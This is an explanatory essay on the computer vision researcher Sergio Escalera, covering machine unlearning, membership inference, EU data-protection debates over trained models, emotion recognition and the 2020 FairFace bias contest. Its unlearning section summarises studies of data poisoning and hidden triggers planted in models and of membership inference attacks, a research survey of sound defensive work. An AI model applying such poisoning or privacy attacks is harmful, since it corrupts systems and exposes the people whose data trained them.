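# Sergio Escalera on machine unlearning, privacy and trustworthy AI

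## Who is Sergio Escalera, and what has he said in his own name?

Sergio Escalera is a professor of computer vision at the University of Barcelona. Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video, and Escalera uses it to study people's faces, posture, gestures, emotions and personality. In 2023 he helped to organise the first competition on machine unlearning, the attempt to change a trained model so that chosen training examples no longer influence it. He wrote his texts on unlearning with colleagues. When he speaks alone, he talks mostly about bias, transparency and keeping people in charge of decisions, and he brings up privacy late.

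He earned his doctorate at the Computer Vision Center (CVC), a research institute near Barcelona, and still works there alongside his university post. He leads the Human Pose Recovery and Behavior Analysis group, which spans both institutions. The Universitat de Barcelona's undated staff profile, *Dr. Sergio Escalera Guerrero*, credits him with more than 250 research papers and with co-creating Codalab, an open-source platform for running research competitions. He is vice-president of ChaLearn, a non-profit that organises such competitions, and a fellow of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. His ELLIS member page, *Sergio Escalera*, lists bias and fairness, ethics, and privacy and data protection among his topics.

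The group's page at the Computer Vision Center, *Human Pose Recovery and Behavior Analysis*, lists surveillance, education, home entertainment and the monitoring of people who need assistance as possible uses of this research. Training these systems creates a privacy problem because it requires pictures of real people, who can't change their faces after a leak the way they can change a password. The output is also sensitive because the software estimates mood and character, which someone walking past a camera has not agreed to reveal.

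Bias is harder to explain and measure. *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning*, a 2023 paper based on a keynote by the biometrics researcher Julian Fierrez, traces the gap in accuracy between demographic groups largely to training data that represent society poorly. Test data can have the same fault, which makes it impossible to measure fairness correctly. More diverse photos may not fully solve the problem, though. In the abstract of an IMDEA Software talk, *Bias in Deep Face Models* (2026), Ignacio de la Serna of the Max Planck Institute describes disparities in the neuron activations and parameters of face recognition networks, as well as in their final decisions, and calls the resulting errors difficult to comprehend.

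### Machine unlearning, by one example

Suppose a company trains a model to estimate people's ages from photos of their faces, and one of those people, Marta, later withdraws her photos. Escalera and his co-organisers built their competition on a scenario of this kind and describe it on the Machine Unlearning Challenge website. The company can easily delete Marta's files, but training has already used them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that turn a photo into an estimated age, and no particular weight corresponds to her. Her photos form the forget set, the training examples whose influence must be removed, while everyone else's form the retain set, whose influence may stay.

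The obvious remedy is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), the competition's findings paper, treats the retrained model as the ideal. But retraining a large model takes too much computation for a company to do it every time someone like Marta writes in. An unlearning algorithm instead edits the existing weights, and it succeeds to the extent that nobody can tell the edited model from a retrained one.

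This standard requires the model to lose only the difference that Marta's own photos made. The model does not have to fail on her face, because a model that never saw her could still guess her age fairly well from having seen similar faces.

Training involves chance (the starting weights are random, and so is the order of the examples), so each procedure can yield many slightly different models. The formal definition therefore compares probabilities. Write $D$ for the full training set, $S$ for the forget set, $M_r$ for the model that comes out of retraining on $D$ without $S$, and $M_u$ for the model that comes out of unlearning. For every set $R$ of possible models, Triantafillou and colleagues require that

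$$\Pr[M_r \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_u \in R] + \delta,$$

and that the same inequality hold with $M_r$ and $M_u$ swapped. Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean good unlearning. If $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, for instance, no group of models is more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other.

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. For deep neural networks, the only known way to achieve this is to retrain all or part of the model. A company could split its photos among several smaller models and retrain only the ones that used Marta's, but if enough people withdraw, it will have to retrain them all. The smaller models may also perform worse together than one large model. Most research, including the competition, therefore concerns approximate unlearning, in which an update that takes less compute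 is meant to make the model behave like a retrained one. Usually, nobody can derive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for such an update from theory.

An outsider can also probe a model for traces of Marta's data. In *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026) define a membership inference attack as one in which the attacker holds one person's record and tries to determine whether it was in the dataset behind a published statistic or model. They explain that this can breach privacy even though the attacker already has the record, because membership in the patient group of a medical study, for example, reveals that the person has the disease. They add that membership inference is the simplest meaningful attack on privacy, so a model that fails this test may have worse leaks, such as letting an attacker extract the training data.

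They analyse a case simple enough to follow by hand, in which someone publishes only an average. Let $a$ be the published average, $\mu$ the true average of the whole population and $z$ the record of the person in question, each of them a list of $d$ numbers. Apart from a technical trimming step, the attacker computes

$$T = \langle a - \mu,\; z - \mu \rangle,$$

which measures whether the error in the published average points in the direction of this person. For a stranger, $T$ is zero on average. For one of the $n$ people in the dataset it is about $d/n$, because the average leans very slightly towards everybody who went into it, and slight leanings add up over many measurements. Take 100 people with 10,000 independent measurements each, scaled so that every measurement has variance 1. A member then scores about 100, while strangers' scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation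 of about 10. The attacker will rarely confuse the two. An age predictor is a more complicated object than an average, but the attack can use a similar clue, for example unusual confidence in the right answer for a face that was in the training set.

### His own statements, from 2013 to 2023

Escalera described his group's work in an early article for the magazine *ERCIM News*, published around 2013, which he signed alone as Escalera Guerrero. One system combined colour, depth and thermal cameras to recognise people and their belongings, so it could detect thefts in a completely dark room. Another summarised the behaviour of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder to help psychiatrists with diagnosis. He described changes in lighting and people hiding behind objects as obstacles, but did not mention privacy or bias.

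By 2019, the description of his research included the word "ethically". It appears in *Sergio Escalera Guerrero*, a page by ICREA, the Catalan research institution that gave him its ICREA Academia award in 2018. The page, written in the third person, says his main objective is to reproduce human vision by computer so that intelligent systems can "ethically" interpret human behaviour from visual data. It doesn't explain what "ethically" requires. It does say that the data come from "non-invasive" settings, which presumably means that nobody has to wear a sensor or change what they are doing. That is comfortable for a patient in a clinic, but it doesn't guarantee privacy, because it also makes it easier to record people who don't know that a camera is analysing them.

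The same statement credits his models with automatically detecting "feelings and personality profiles". He sounded much more cautious in May 2021, when the journalist Xavier Duran interviewed him about emotion detection for 324.cat, the news site of Catalonia's public broadcaster. The English account, Computer Vision Center's *The ethical issues and limitations of AI technologies to detect emotional states*, quotes him directly twice and otherwise paraphrases him. In the first quotation he says that AI techniques have come a long way but "still have limitations, for example in facial recognition". In the second he says, "We are a long way from being able to analyze complex mental stages" (he probably meant "states"). The rest of the second quotation is garbled in translation, but the gist is clearly that one should study the context and ask whether the benefit outweighs the risk, whether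 the technology helps professionals and whether it discriminates.

The interview's central argument is available only in paraphrase. According to that paraphrase, reading an emotional state is hard, involves many psychological variables and requires help from psychologists and neurologists. The systems are not accurate enough for decisions that affect people's lives, equal opportunities or human rights. They may also be biased, because their makers can knowingly or unknowingly pass on their own biases. AI may therefore support decisions about people, such as in hiring, but should not make them.

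Like Escalera, Catalonia's observatory for AI ethics (OEIAC) regards the task as difficult. Its undated explainer, *Sabeu què és la "Emotion AI"?*, points out that people express emotions with the whole body as well as the face, so physical build and other personal factors complicate any classification. Good enough systems would overcome the objection about accuracy, but the objection about bias would remain, since a system can be right on average and still fail one group far more often than another.

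As the CVC reports it, though, the argument from bias is incomplete. If software is suspect because it inherits its makers' prejudices, a human recruiter is suspect too, so there must be some further reason to leave the decision to the recruiter. Perhaps the reason is that a person can weigh the context and answer for the result, which would fit Escalera's emphasis on context in his own words. A busy recruiter may also simply accept the software's score, in which case the software is in effect making the decision, not just supporting it.

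A system can also show a prejudice that its developers don't have. *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* gives the example of Apple's credit service, which granted men higher limits than women even though its programmers had designed it to ignore gender.

The EU's AI Act, which became law three years after the interview, is stricter than Escalera on emotion recognition at work and in education. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in those settings, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if a manager makes the final decision, whereas Escalera would allow the systems a supporting role. In other settings, the Act generally classes emotion recognition as high-risk and requires human oversight, which is close to his position. The legislators' reasons were also similar to his, with the preamble citing limited reliability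 and the risk of discriminatory outcomes. The medical exception leaves room for rehabilitation and support for diagnosing mental illness, which are among the uses the CVC defends in its account of the interview.

The slides for Escalera's 2022 talk at the University of Hamburg, *Visual and Multimodal Learning Systems for Human Behavior Understanding*, present some of these worries as research aims. His closing slide lists explainability "for transparency", the detection and mitigation of bias "for fairness", and "uncertainty estimation and human in the loop". The last item looks like a technical counterpart to what he told 324.cat, because a system that can estimate its uncertainty can hand doubtful cases to a person. He also lists synthetic data as a way to fill gaps in the data distribution, which treats bias as something that comes from the data and engineers can work on. The applications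 in the talk are mostly medical, including monitoring the facial expressions of people with schizophrenia and helping people with dementia live independently.

He does not mention privacy on that closing slide. One item even works against it, since he wants to use self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, "to manage huge amount of data". Having more faces in the training set means more people might later ask to have theirs removed.

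Privacy does appear a year later, in his organiser profile on the Machine Unlearning Challenge website. The profile is unsigned and written in the third person. It mentions his work on "inclusive and transparent analysis of humans" and ends with his interest in the privacy aspect of membership inference and in "associated mechanisms for membership detection and unlearning". This sentence is the most direct individual statement on unlearning that carries his name, though it makes no argument. Other organisers' profiles on the same page say more about the subject. Eleni Triantafillou of Google DeepMind, for example, had co-authored two papers on unlearning that year, and Peter Triantafillou of the University of Warwick explains how his research on deleting data from databases led him to unlearning.

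There seems to be no talk, interview or university news item in which Escalera himself speaks about unlearning, but his colleagues have discussed it publicly. Fabian Pedregosa and Eleni Triantafillou signed Google Research's *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* (2023), so its wording is theirs. Triantafillou presented the results at a conference on lifelong learning in *Are we making progress in machine unlearning?* (2024), and thanked Escalera as one of eighteen colleagues. In Barcelona, Julio Jacques Junior, a member of Escalera's group and a fellow organiser, supervised Gil Hernández's bachelor's thesis, *Challenging Forgets* (2025), on how the choice of forget set affects unlearning.

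The case for unlearning therefore has to come from joint statements, including the abstract published by NeurIPS (2023), which appeals to a person's legal right to be forgotten. The findings paper, for instance, has fifteen authors, including Escalera. His name on it is good evidence that he endorses its position, but it cannot show which sentences he wrote or whether he would have made the case the same way on his own.

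## Why do Escalera and his co-organisers say that models must be able to forget?

The organisers start from people's legal right to make companies erase their personal data. Deep models memorise some of their training data, so a company that deletes someone's photo may still keep a trace of it in any model trained on it. Retraining for every request would cost too much, so the company needs a cheaper way to remove the trace.

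The abstract on the NeurIPS site contains only the first two steps. The organisers want users to be able to exercise their right to be forgotten, but they say this is difficult with deep models, which "tend to memorize information from their training data". The competition's website, *Machine Unlearning Competition*, has the same two steps and cites the GDPR and Canada's Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act. Nobody signed either text individually, so both represent the organisers as a group, including Escalera.

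Fabian Pedregosa and Eleni Triantafillou give the steps about databases and cost in the Google Research announcement. They wrote it "on behalf of the organization team" and listed Escalera among the team's fourteen members. *Machine Unlearning*, a set of slides by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues with Escalera's name on the title page, also presents the whole argument.

The argument depends heavily on what "memorise" means. Most of what a useful model learns is general, such as the fact that wrinkles go with age. A model memorises when it stores details of single examples. The slides mention language models that reveal people's work addresses and email addresses when given the right prompt. An age predictor only outputs an age, so nobody can simply ask it for Marta's photo. But it may well reveal that her photo was in the training set, which is the risk Pedregosa and Triantafillou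 describe in the announcement. The leak in the competition's own scenario is therefore much smaller than the word "memorise" suggests.

### Does the right to erasure reach into a model?

Article 17 of the GDPR requires an organisation to erase someone's personal data "without undue delay", but only on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully. Marta could rely on having withdrawn her consent, if the company has no other legal basis for using her photos. Exceptions include freedom of expression, legal obligations, legal claims and scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. The research exception could matter to a university group like Escalera's.

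The organisers mention none of these conditions in the abstract or on the website. They also overstate Canadian law. The act they cite lets people withdraw consent and directs companies to destroy data they no longer need, but it contains no general right to erasure.

The slides illustrate the right with Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard who objected that a Google search for his name still brought up a 1998 newspaper notice about the auction of his property. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in his favour in 2014. Google had to remove the link only from the results for his name, and the newspaper kept its page. Unlearning differs from this case because it concerns what a model retains rather than what a system shows people.

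The slides also link to an American case that fits better because it concerned faces and trained models. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, over its use of facial recognition, and had to delete the models it had built from users' photos. However, the agency had accused Everalbum of deceiving its users, and the remedy was to destroy whole models, which unlearning is supposed to avoid.

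It is not settled whether Article 17 covers models. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note that machine learning researchers often assume it does, but call the question "still very much up for debate". The answer depends largely on whether a trained model contains personal data.

At Ireland's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, issued its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* in December 2024. It concludes that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Information about people may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters even if its makers never meant it to reveal anything about them. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract training data about individuals from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood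 of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. National authorities must assess both likelihoods case by case, taking into account all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

On this view, Marta's right plausibly covers the age predictor if someone could extract information about her from it with reasonable effort. If not, the model is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply to it. The organisers ask for more than the EDPB does, because they want to remove all of her photos' influence, including influence that nobody could trace back to her. Unlearning could still help a company pass the EDPB's tests, and the company might benefit greatly from passing them. If a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of using the model.

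The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection had reached the opposite conclusion about large language models five months earlier, in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). These models break text into tokens, which are mostly fragments of words, and learn how likely one token is to follow another. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these pieces refers to anybody. The commissioner infers that the model stores no personal data, so people can demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not from the model itself. The commissioner argues that attacks that extract training data don't change this conclusion, because they take disproportionate effort and may be illegal.

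The argument from tokens seems weak. A text file also consists of pieces that identify nobody, and it contains personal data because of how the pieces are arranged. The commissioner replies that a model differs from an encrypted file because no key can restore the model's whole training set. That is true, but it is little help to a person whose address the model can reproduce. The point about effort is stronger and close to the EDPB's own test, although easier attacks would undermine it.

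Age predictors don't use tokens, so the Hamburg paper doesn't directly cover Marta's case. But it has a footnote on membership inference, the leak that matters most for her. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection considers that such attacks show only that a model was probably trained on certain data, not whether it still stores them. The EDPB, however, lists membership inference among the things an attacker might realistically learn from a model, and treats this as a reason to demand evidence before accepting that the model is anonymous.

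Other German regulators are closer to the EDPB's view. Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority holds that the numbers an AI system uses to encode data may identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. In July 2025 the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) opened a consultation on AI models, stating that they can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

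The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the European Commission proposed counting information as personal data only for an organisation that could identify the person by means it is likely to use. The Commission also wanted to state explicitly that companies may rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI without asking for consent. In May 2026, a compromise text among the member states deleted both proposals, as reported in Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

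The member states agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data but make AI training easier. The privacy group noyb says the change creates "massive loopholes for AI". The change isn't law yet, because the member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. If companies no longer needed consent for training, Marta would have to object to the training rather than withdraw her consent.

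### Removing bad data

In the Google Research announcement, Pedregosa and Triantafillou give a second reason for unlearning: it could remove outdated, mislabelled, harmful or manipulated data. More tentatively, they suggest it may help correct the unfair treatment of demographic groups. This brings unlearning closer to Escalera's own worries about biased decisions, though the organisers don't make the point in the abstract or on the website.

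*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) argues that these purposes need different tests of success. Three of its four authors helped to organise the competition. Under its test for privacy, the model should make as many errors on the forget set as a retrained model would, and no more. If it did unusually badly on Marta's photos, an attacker could guess that someone had made it forget them. For bias, the model should make as many errors on the forget set as possible, because the labels there represent the unwanted behaviour. For mislabelled data, it should stop confusing the classes that the wrong labels mixed up.

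Their method, SCRUB, starts with a copy of the trained model. It alternates between pushing the copy's predictions away from the original's on the forget set and pulling them back towards the original's on the retain set. In one experiment, they used it to remove 100 images of a single class from an image classifier, then trained an attacker to tell the forgotten images from images the model had never seen. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The attacker was right 65.3 per cent of the time before unlearning and 78.0 per cent afterwards, so SCRUB had made privacy worse. To fix this, they saved the model after every round and went back to the version whose error on the forgotten images was closest to the final model's error on similar unseen images. This lowered the attacker's accuracy to 58.7 per cent, compared with 54.0 per cent against a retrained model.

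SCRUB needed no such correction for mislabelled data. The researchers swapped the labels of 100 training images between two classes, and the model trained on them confused the two classes 92 times on average in testing. Retraining without the mislabelled images reduced this to 18.3, and SCRUB reduced it to 19.7. Further training on just the correctly labelled images reduced it only to 79.3.

There is less evidence that unlearning reduces bias. Kurmanji and colleagues tested bias removal by making models forget ordinary images, so they showed that SCRUB can produce high error on chosen examples, but not that it makes a biased system fairer. Unlearning also only removes data. If a face analysis system performs badly on a group because its training set had too few of their faces, deleting other people's photos won't add more.

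Manipulated data are a harder test of unlearning than accidental errors. In a data poisoning attack, someone alters a small part of the training set to make the model misbehave. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods using the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10 per cent of the original training compute, a limit inspired by the competition. No method removed every kind of poison.

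In one experiment, the poison was meant to lower the general accuracy of a classifier trained on 50,000 small images. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on test images after ten epochs (passes through the data) of unlearning or retraining.

| Treatment | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 69.62% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.24% | 89.24% |
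| Further training on clean images | 87.71% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 84.15% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.20% | 63.80% |
| Retraining the last layers only | 49.90% | 43.26% |

Further training on clean images, the simplest method, did best with 750 poisoned images, recovering about four fifths of the lost accuracy. SCRUB recovered about half, and changing only the last layers made the model even less accurate. However, further training typically failed against poisons that make the model misclassify particular images.

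Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two explanations, with some support from experiments on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model's weights further than ordinary examples do, so a small compute budget may not be enough to move them back. Poisoned examples may also move the weights in directions that further training on clean data hardly affects.

Marta's photos are not poison, so a company might remove them more easily. But another experiment bears on privacy. The researchers added random noise, too faint to see, to some training images and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they checked whether the model's gradients, which show how its error responds to small changes in an image, still lined up with the recorded noise. The attack on a published average uses the same kind of comparison. Most methods looked successful under a standard membership inference attack, but the noise test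 showed that none had fully removed the images' influence. A regulator who relied on the standard attack could wrongly conclude that a company had complied.

Other studies are somewhat more encouraging. *MUBox* (2025) found that results varied greatly with the type of attack, but one method, which pushes many of a model's weights towards zero, coped well with thousands of flipped labels. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* covers a case that Pawelczyk and colleagues excluded, where the company has found only some of the bad data. When attackers had manipulated 1 per cent of the training set, even retraining from scratch failed if the company knew only 80 per cent of the manipulated examples, because the rest stayed in the retain set. But a method that weakens the weights most important to the known examples removed one kind of hidden trigger when the company knew just 10 per cent of the manipulated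 ones, so retraining is no longer the ideal for this purpose. Unidentified data should be less of a problem for privacy requests, because the person asking can often say which data are theirs.

### What removal leaves in place

Even perfect removal doesn't control what a model can output. Bogen and colleagues, who include the competition organisers Eleni Triantafillou and Peter Kairouz, raise this objection to using unlearning as a general solution for generative AI. They distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing certain outputs, and argue that neither guarantees the other. One of their examples is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still produce something very like Mickey Mouse, because its training pictures included people's own photos of the character.

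The same can happen with personal data. If a company retrains a model without one patient's records, the model may still infer the patient's health when a user types in their address and demographic details, because it learned from similar people. Deciding what to remove is also difficult. If Marta asks a company to forget her photos, the company must decide whether to include family pictures, or pictures in which she is walking past in the background. Participants in the competition didn't have to make this decision, because the organisers supplied the forget set.

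The best reply, from the same paper, is that the objection mainly concerns generative models, which can produce an almost unlimited range of text or images. A classifier chooses from a short, fixed list, so an age predictor could never draw Marta's face, with or without her photos in its training data. The paper also accepts that removal may be enough when the complaint is that a company used someone's data without consent. It may not matter that the model can still draw conclusions about the person if those conclusions rest on data other people agreed to share.

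With this reply, the organisers' case largely holds for the age predictor. The reply works less well for systems that estimate emotion and personality, on which Escalera has spent much of his career. Those systems can also have only a few possible outputs, but a single one may be sensitive. If an employer's software labels Marta as anxious in a job interview, it makes little difference to her whether her photos helped to train it.

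## Why does Escalera use competitions to study bias and privacy?

Escalera was organising competitions on the analysis of people long before the one on unlearning. In 2020 he helped run one on bias in face recognition and another on detecting people without revealing who they are. He argues that a contest draws researchers to a problem, lets them compare methods under the same conditions and leaves data for others to use. The face recognition contest did most of this, but its organisers had to measure fairness as a number, which leaves out much of what people mean by fairness.

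### How a competition works

The organisers choose a task, such as deciding whether two photos show the same person, and publish examples with the correct answers so that entrants can train their models. They then release test examples without the answers. Entrants send in their models' predictions, a program scores them against the hidden answers, and a leaderboard ranks the teams. Competitions often have a long phase in which teams can try things out and see how they score, followed by a short one on fresh test data that decides the ranking. Afterwards the organisers usually check the winners' code and publish an analysis.

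ChaLearn has run most of its contests on CodaLab, a platform that Escalera's university credits him with co-creating. Microsoft and Stanford University started CodaLab in 2013, and ChaLearn joined as co-developer a year later, according to the project history on Codabench, CodaLab's successor. Teams can submit code as well as predictions. *CodaLab Competitions* (Pavão, Guyon and colleagues, 2022), which Escalera co-wrote, describes how the platform then runs every program in the same software environment, on machines that the teams share fairly.

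### His case for competitions

In his slides for the Hamburg talk, Escalera writes that ChaLearn organises challenges "to stimulate research in this field", that it promotes open data, and that the websites of past challenges stay open to new submissions as "ever-going benchmarks". He counts more than 20 datasets and more than 20 challenges.

Escalera and Weimer (2018) write that competitions show "what works and what does not", force researchers to try unusual approaches and supply new datasets. Their notes appear in *The NIPS ’17 Competition*, a book on the first official competition track at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. They had accepted five of 23 proposals for the track and hoped to make it as academically rigorous as the best competitions elsewhere.

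ChaLearn's early contests on recognising gestures support the first of these claims. Escalera, Baró and colleagues (2017), in *ChaLearn Looking at People*, recall that a US military research programme on deep learning helped to fund the 2011–12 contest. None of the entrants used deep learning that year, but an entry that did won the following year. A result like this is persuasive because the winners did not choose the test, but it doesn't prove that the contest caused the advance. Escalante and Kruchinina (2023), in *Academic Competitions*, make the same distinction about ImageNet, the image classification contest that made deep learning famous. They call it a catalyst and a test bed, but say that it did not itself produce the new methods.

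Xu, Escalera and colleagues (2021) make the clearest case for fair comparison in *Codabench*. They write that published results are "hardly comparable" because researchers use their own hardware, software, code and data. They distinguish a competition, which collects solutions quickly and usually ends in a single ranking, from a benchmark, which can run for years and encourages people to share their methods. Codabench is meant for benchmarks. They say the platform guarantees reproducibility, which is true in the narrow sense that anyone can run the same code in the same environment and should get much the same score. This doesn't show whether a face recognition system would do as well on other people's faces.

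### The 2020 contest on face recognition

In their 2017 review, Escalera and colleagues listed face recognition among the problems that one could consider solved, "at least in certain scenarios". By 2020, most studies of bias in face recognition had found that it was more accurate for men and for people with light skin. *FairFace Challenge at ECCV 2020* (Sixta, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2020), which has Escalera as its last author, describes a contest to reduce this gap.

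The organisers assembled 152,917 images of 6,139 people, mostly from an existing collection called IJB-C. Annotators labelled each person as male or female and as having light or dark skin, giving four groups. They also recorded age group, glasses, head pose, the size of the face and whether the image came from a video. The organisers left the data unbalanced, with far more light-skinned men than dark-skinned women, because real datasets tend to be. Entrants had to score about a million pairs of test photos by how likely each pair was to show the same person.

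Sixta and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a system gives a higher score to a random pair showing one person than to a random pair showing two. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system 1. For bias, they compared the four groups under matching conditions. Let $x$ be one combination of the other attributes, for instance two people over 65 with glasses, photographed from the front. The shortfall of group $a$ is its distance from the best group under those conditions:

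$$d(a,x)=\max_{b}\,\mathrm{AUC}(b,x)-\mathrm{AUC}(a,x).$$

They averaged each group's shortfall over all the combinations, giving $\bar d(a)$, and defined

$$\text{Bias}=\max_a \bar d(a)-\min_a \bar d(a).$$

Suppose all four groups score 0.99 without glasses, but with glasses dark-skinned women score 0.95 while everyone else stays at 0.99. If these are the only two combinations, dark-skinned women have an average shortfall of 0.02 and the other groups have none, so the bias is 0.02.

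The organisers calculated bias separately for pairs showing the same person and pairs showing different people. They then averaged each team's ranks on accuracy and the two bias scores, so bias counted twice as much as accuracy. A system that guesses at random could rank well under this scheme, because it is equally bad for everyone and so has almost no bias. The organisers therefore required every winner to be more accurate than their simple baseline model.

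The contest attracted 151 registrations, and 36 teams reached the final phase, slightly more than the 30 entries that *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) gives as typical for CodaLab. Kaggle, Google's much larger platform, typically gets 1,200. The baseline had an accuracy of 0.859 and bias scores of about 0.06. The winning team, paranoidai, reached an accuracy of 0.99997, with both bias scores below 0.0001. In training, it gave less weight to pairs of people who were easy to tell apart, and it added a second model for the hard cases. The runner-up rebalanced the data and combined eight models. The third team trained its model to produce similar scores for the different groups.

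Some bias remained. Across the top ten teams, the average shortfall on pairs of different people was 0.000178 for dark-skinned women and 0.000048 for light-skinned men, so the systems were more likely to mistake two dark-skinned women for the same person. Such an error could let a stranger unlock someone's phone or send the police to the wrong home. The pattern was reversed on pairs showing the same person, where the systems more often failed to recognise men.

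The winner's results show how an average can hide a problem. On pairs of different people, dark-skinned women had by far the largest average shortfall, but they were the worst-off group in only 7.5 per cent of the combinations, so their errors must have been concentrated in a few kinds of pair. The shortfall was indeed much larger when both people wore glasses.

These differences are tiny, and because they come from one dataset in 2020, they can't show how systems perform today. But the problem has not gone away. In the 2026 talk mentioned earlier, Ignacio de la Serna still described disparities between groups in the decisions of face recognition networks.

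### Winning without learning much

A team can win a competition by tuning existing methods without discovering anything. Escalante and Kruchinina generally favour competitions, but warn that "super-tuned" standard solutions often overshadow new findings. One of these critics, Escalante, has organised many contests with Escalera.

On the face recognition contest's forum, prospective entrant omer.sumer (2020) argued in *Use of additional training data or pretrained representations* that teams should use only the data provided and no pretrained models, since otherwise nobody could tell what the methods themselves contributed to fairness. The organisers agreed that this would be interesting, but the top two teams both used outside data, so their systems may be fairer because of their training methods or simply because they were trained on more faces.

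The organisers' main remedy was to require the top teams to submit their code and a "fact sheet" describing their method. From these, Sixta and colleagues concluded that the winners had combined several strategies and that no general approach worked best. To find out which strategy reduced the bias, someone would have to remove them one at a time and retest the system. Escalante and Kruchinina recommend such experiments, along with prizes for originality that do not depend on the score.

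### Can one trust the ranking?

Every score the organisers publish reveals a little about the hidden answers. If a team guesses at random on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one set of guesses will get about 50 per cent right, but the best of 100 sets will probably get about 54 per cent. The team has learned only which guesses were lucky. Real entrants do something similar when they keep the changes that raise their score and drop the rest.

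Organisers usually respond by limiting the number of submissions and saving part of the test data for the final ranking. Submission limits are hard to enforce. The organisers of another CodaLab contest series report in *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) that some entrants seem to have got round them by opening several accounts. *The Ladder* (2015) proposed a different defence, in which the leaderboard shows a new score only if it clearly beats the team's previous best, but *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) showed that this method could fail badly when the test set is small.

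In practice the damage seems limited. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that scores on the public and the reserved data generally rise and fall together, though with considerable variation and some large gaps. *MS MARCO* (2021) estimated that the public leader in a contest on ranking search results would come third or fourth on private queries, depending on the metric. There were only 45 private queries, so some of that drop may be due to chance.

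The final phase of the face recognition contest lasted just over a week and allowed five submissions a day. The winner made 39. One team was joint second in the first phase, after 133 submissions, but fell to sixteenth in the final, and its accuracy dropped from 0.9994 to 0.9935. That looks like overfitting, although the final test pairs were also different. The order near the top also depended on the scoring rule. If accuracy had counted as much as the two bias scores together, the second and third teams would have swapped places. The contest is good evidence that the leading systems were much better than the baseline, but weak evidence about which was the fairest.

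### Can a number measure fairness?

Sixta and colleagues treated age, glasses, head pose and the other recorded conditions as legitimate reasons for a system to be less accurate. Their example is glasses, which people can take off, but people can't change their age. Because the formula compares only people of the same age group, a system that failed everyone over 65 equally often would show no bias.

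The measure has other limits. It uses only two categories for gender and two for skin colour, which the paper describes as imperfect. It also summarises performance over every possible threshold for declaring a match, whereas a phone maker or a police force must choose one. AnyVision, which sold face recognition and so had an interest in the test, labelled the data, sponsored the prizes and had an employee among the paper's authors.

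Any measure of fairness rests on ethical choices, and the organisers set theirs out in a diagram of what may legitimately affect accuracy. ChaLearn's *Challenge description*, on the contest's website, says that this approach exposes such choices to criticism and opens the discussion to more people. Someone who thinks age should count can download the data, the scoring program and the winners' code and calculate a different result. This is a good defence, but it doesn't address harms that lie outside the calculation. A surveillance system that recognised everybody perfectly would have a bias of zero and could still do harm. Sixta and colleagues accept this point in principle, since they call equal accuracy necessary but not sufficient for a legitimate use of face recognition.

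### Open data and privacy

Publishing the data makes such checks possible, but it also spreads images of thousands of people's faces. ChaLearn's *Fair Face Recognition (ECCV'20)* offers the images for download, with labels for skin colour and gender. If Marta were in these images, ChaLearn could delete its own copies but not those other researchers had already downloaded. Escalante and Kruchinina advise organisers to anonymise data before release, but this can hardly be done when the task is to recognise faces.

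ChaLearn has also released the test answers, so the test is no longer blind. ChaLearn (2020) lists no phase after July 2020 on the contest's CodaLab page. Researchers can still use the data to compare methods, but they have to score their own results, which falls short of the lasting benchmark Escalera described in Hamburg.

Organisers could keep the data private instead. Pavão and colleagues point out that CodaLab can train and test entrants' programs on confidential data that never leaves the organisers' machines. This is much safer than handing out the photos, but their claim that it avoids "any leakage" is too optimistic, because entrants get back predictions and logs, and a model's predictions can reveal whether someone was in its training data.

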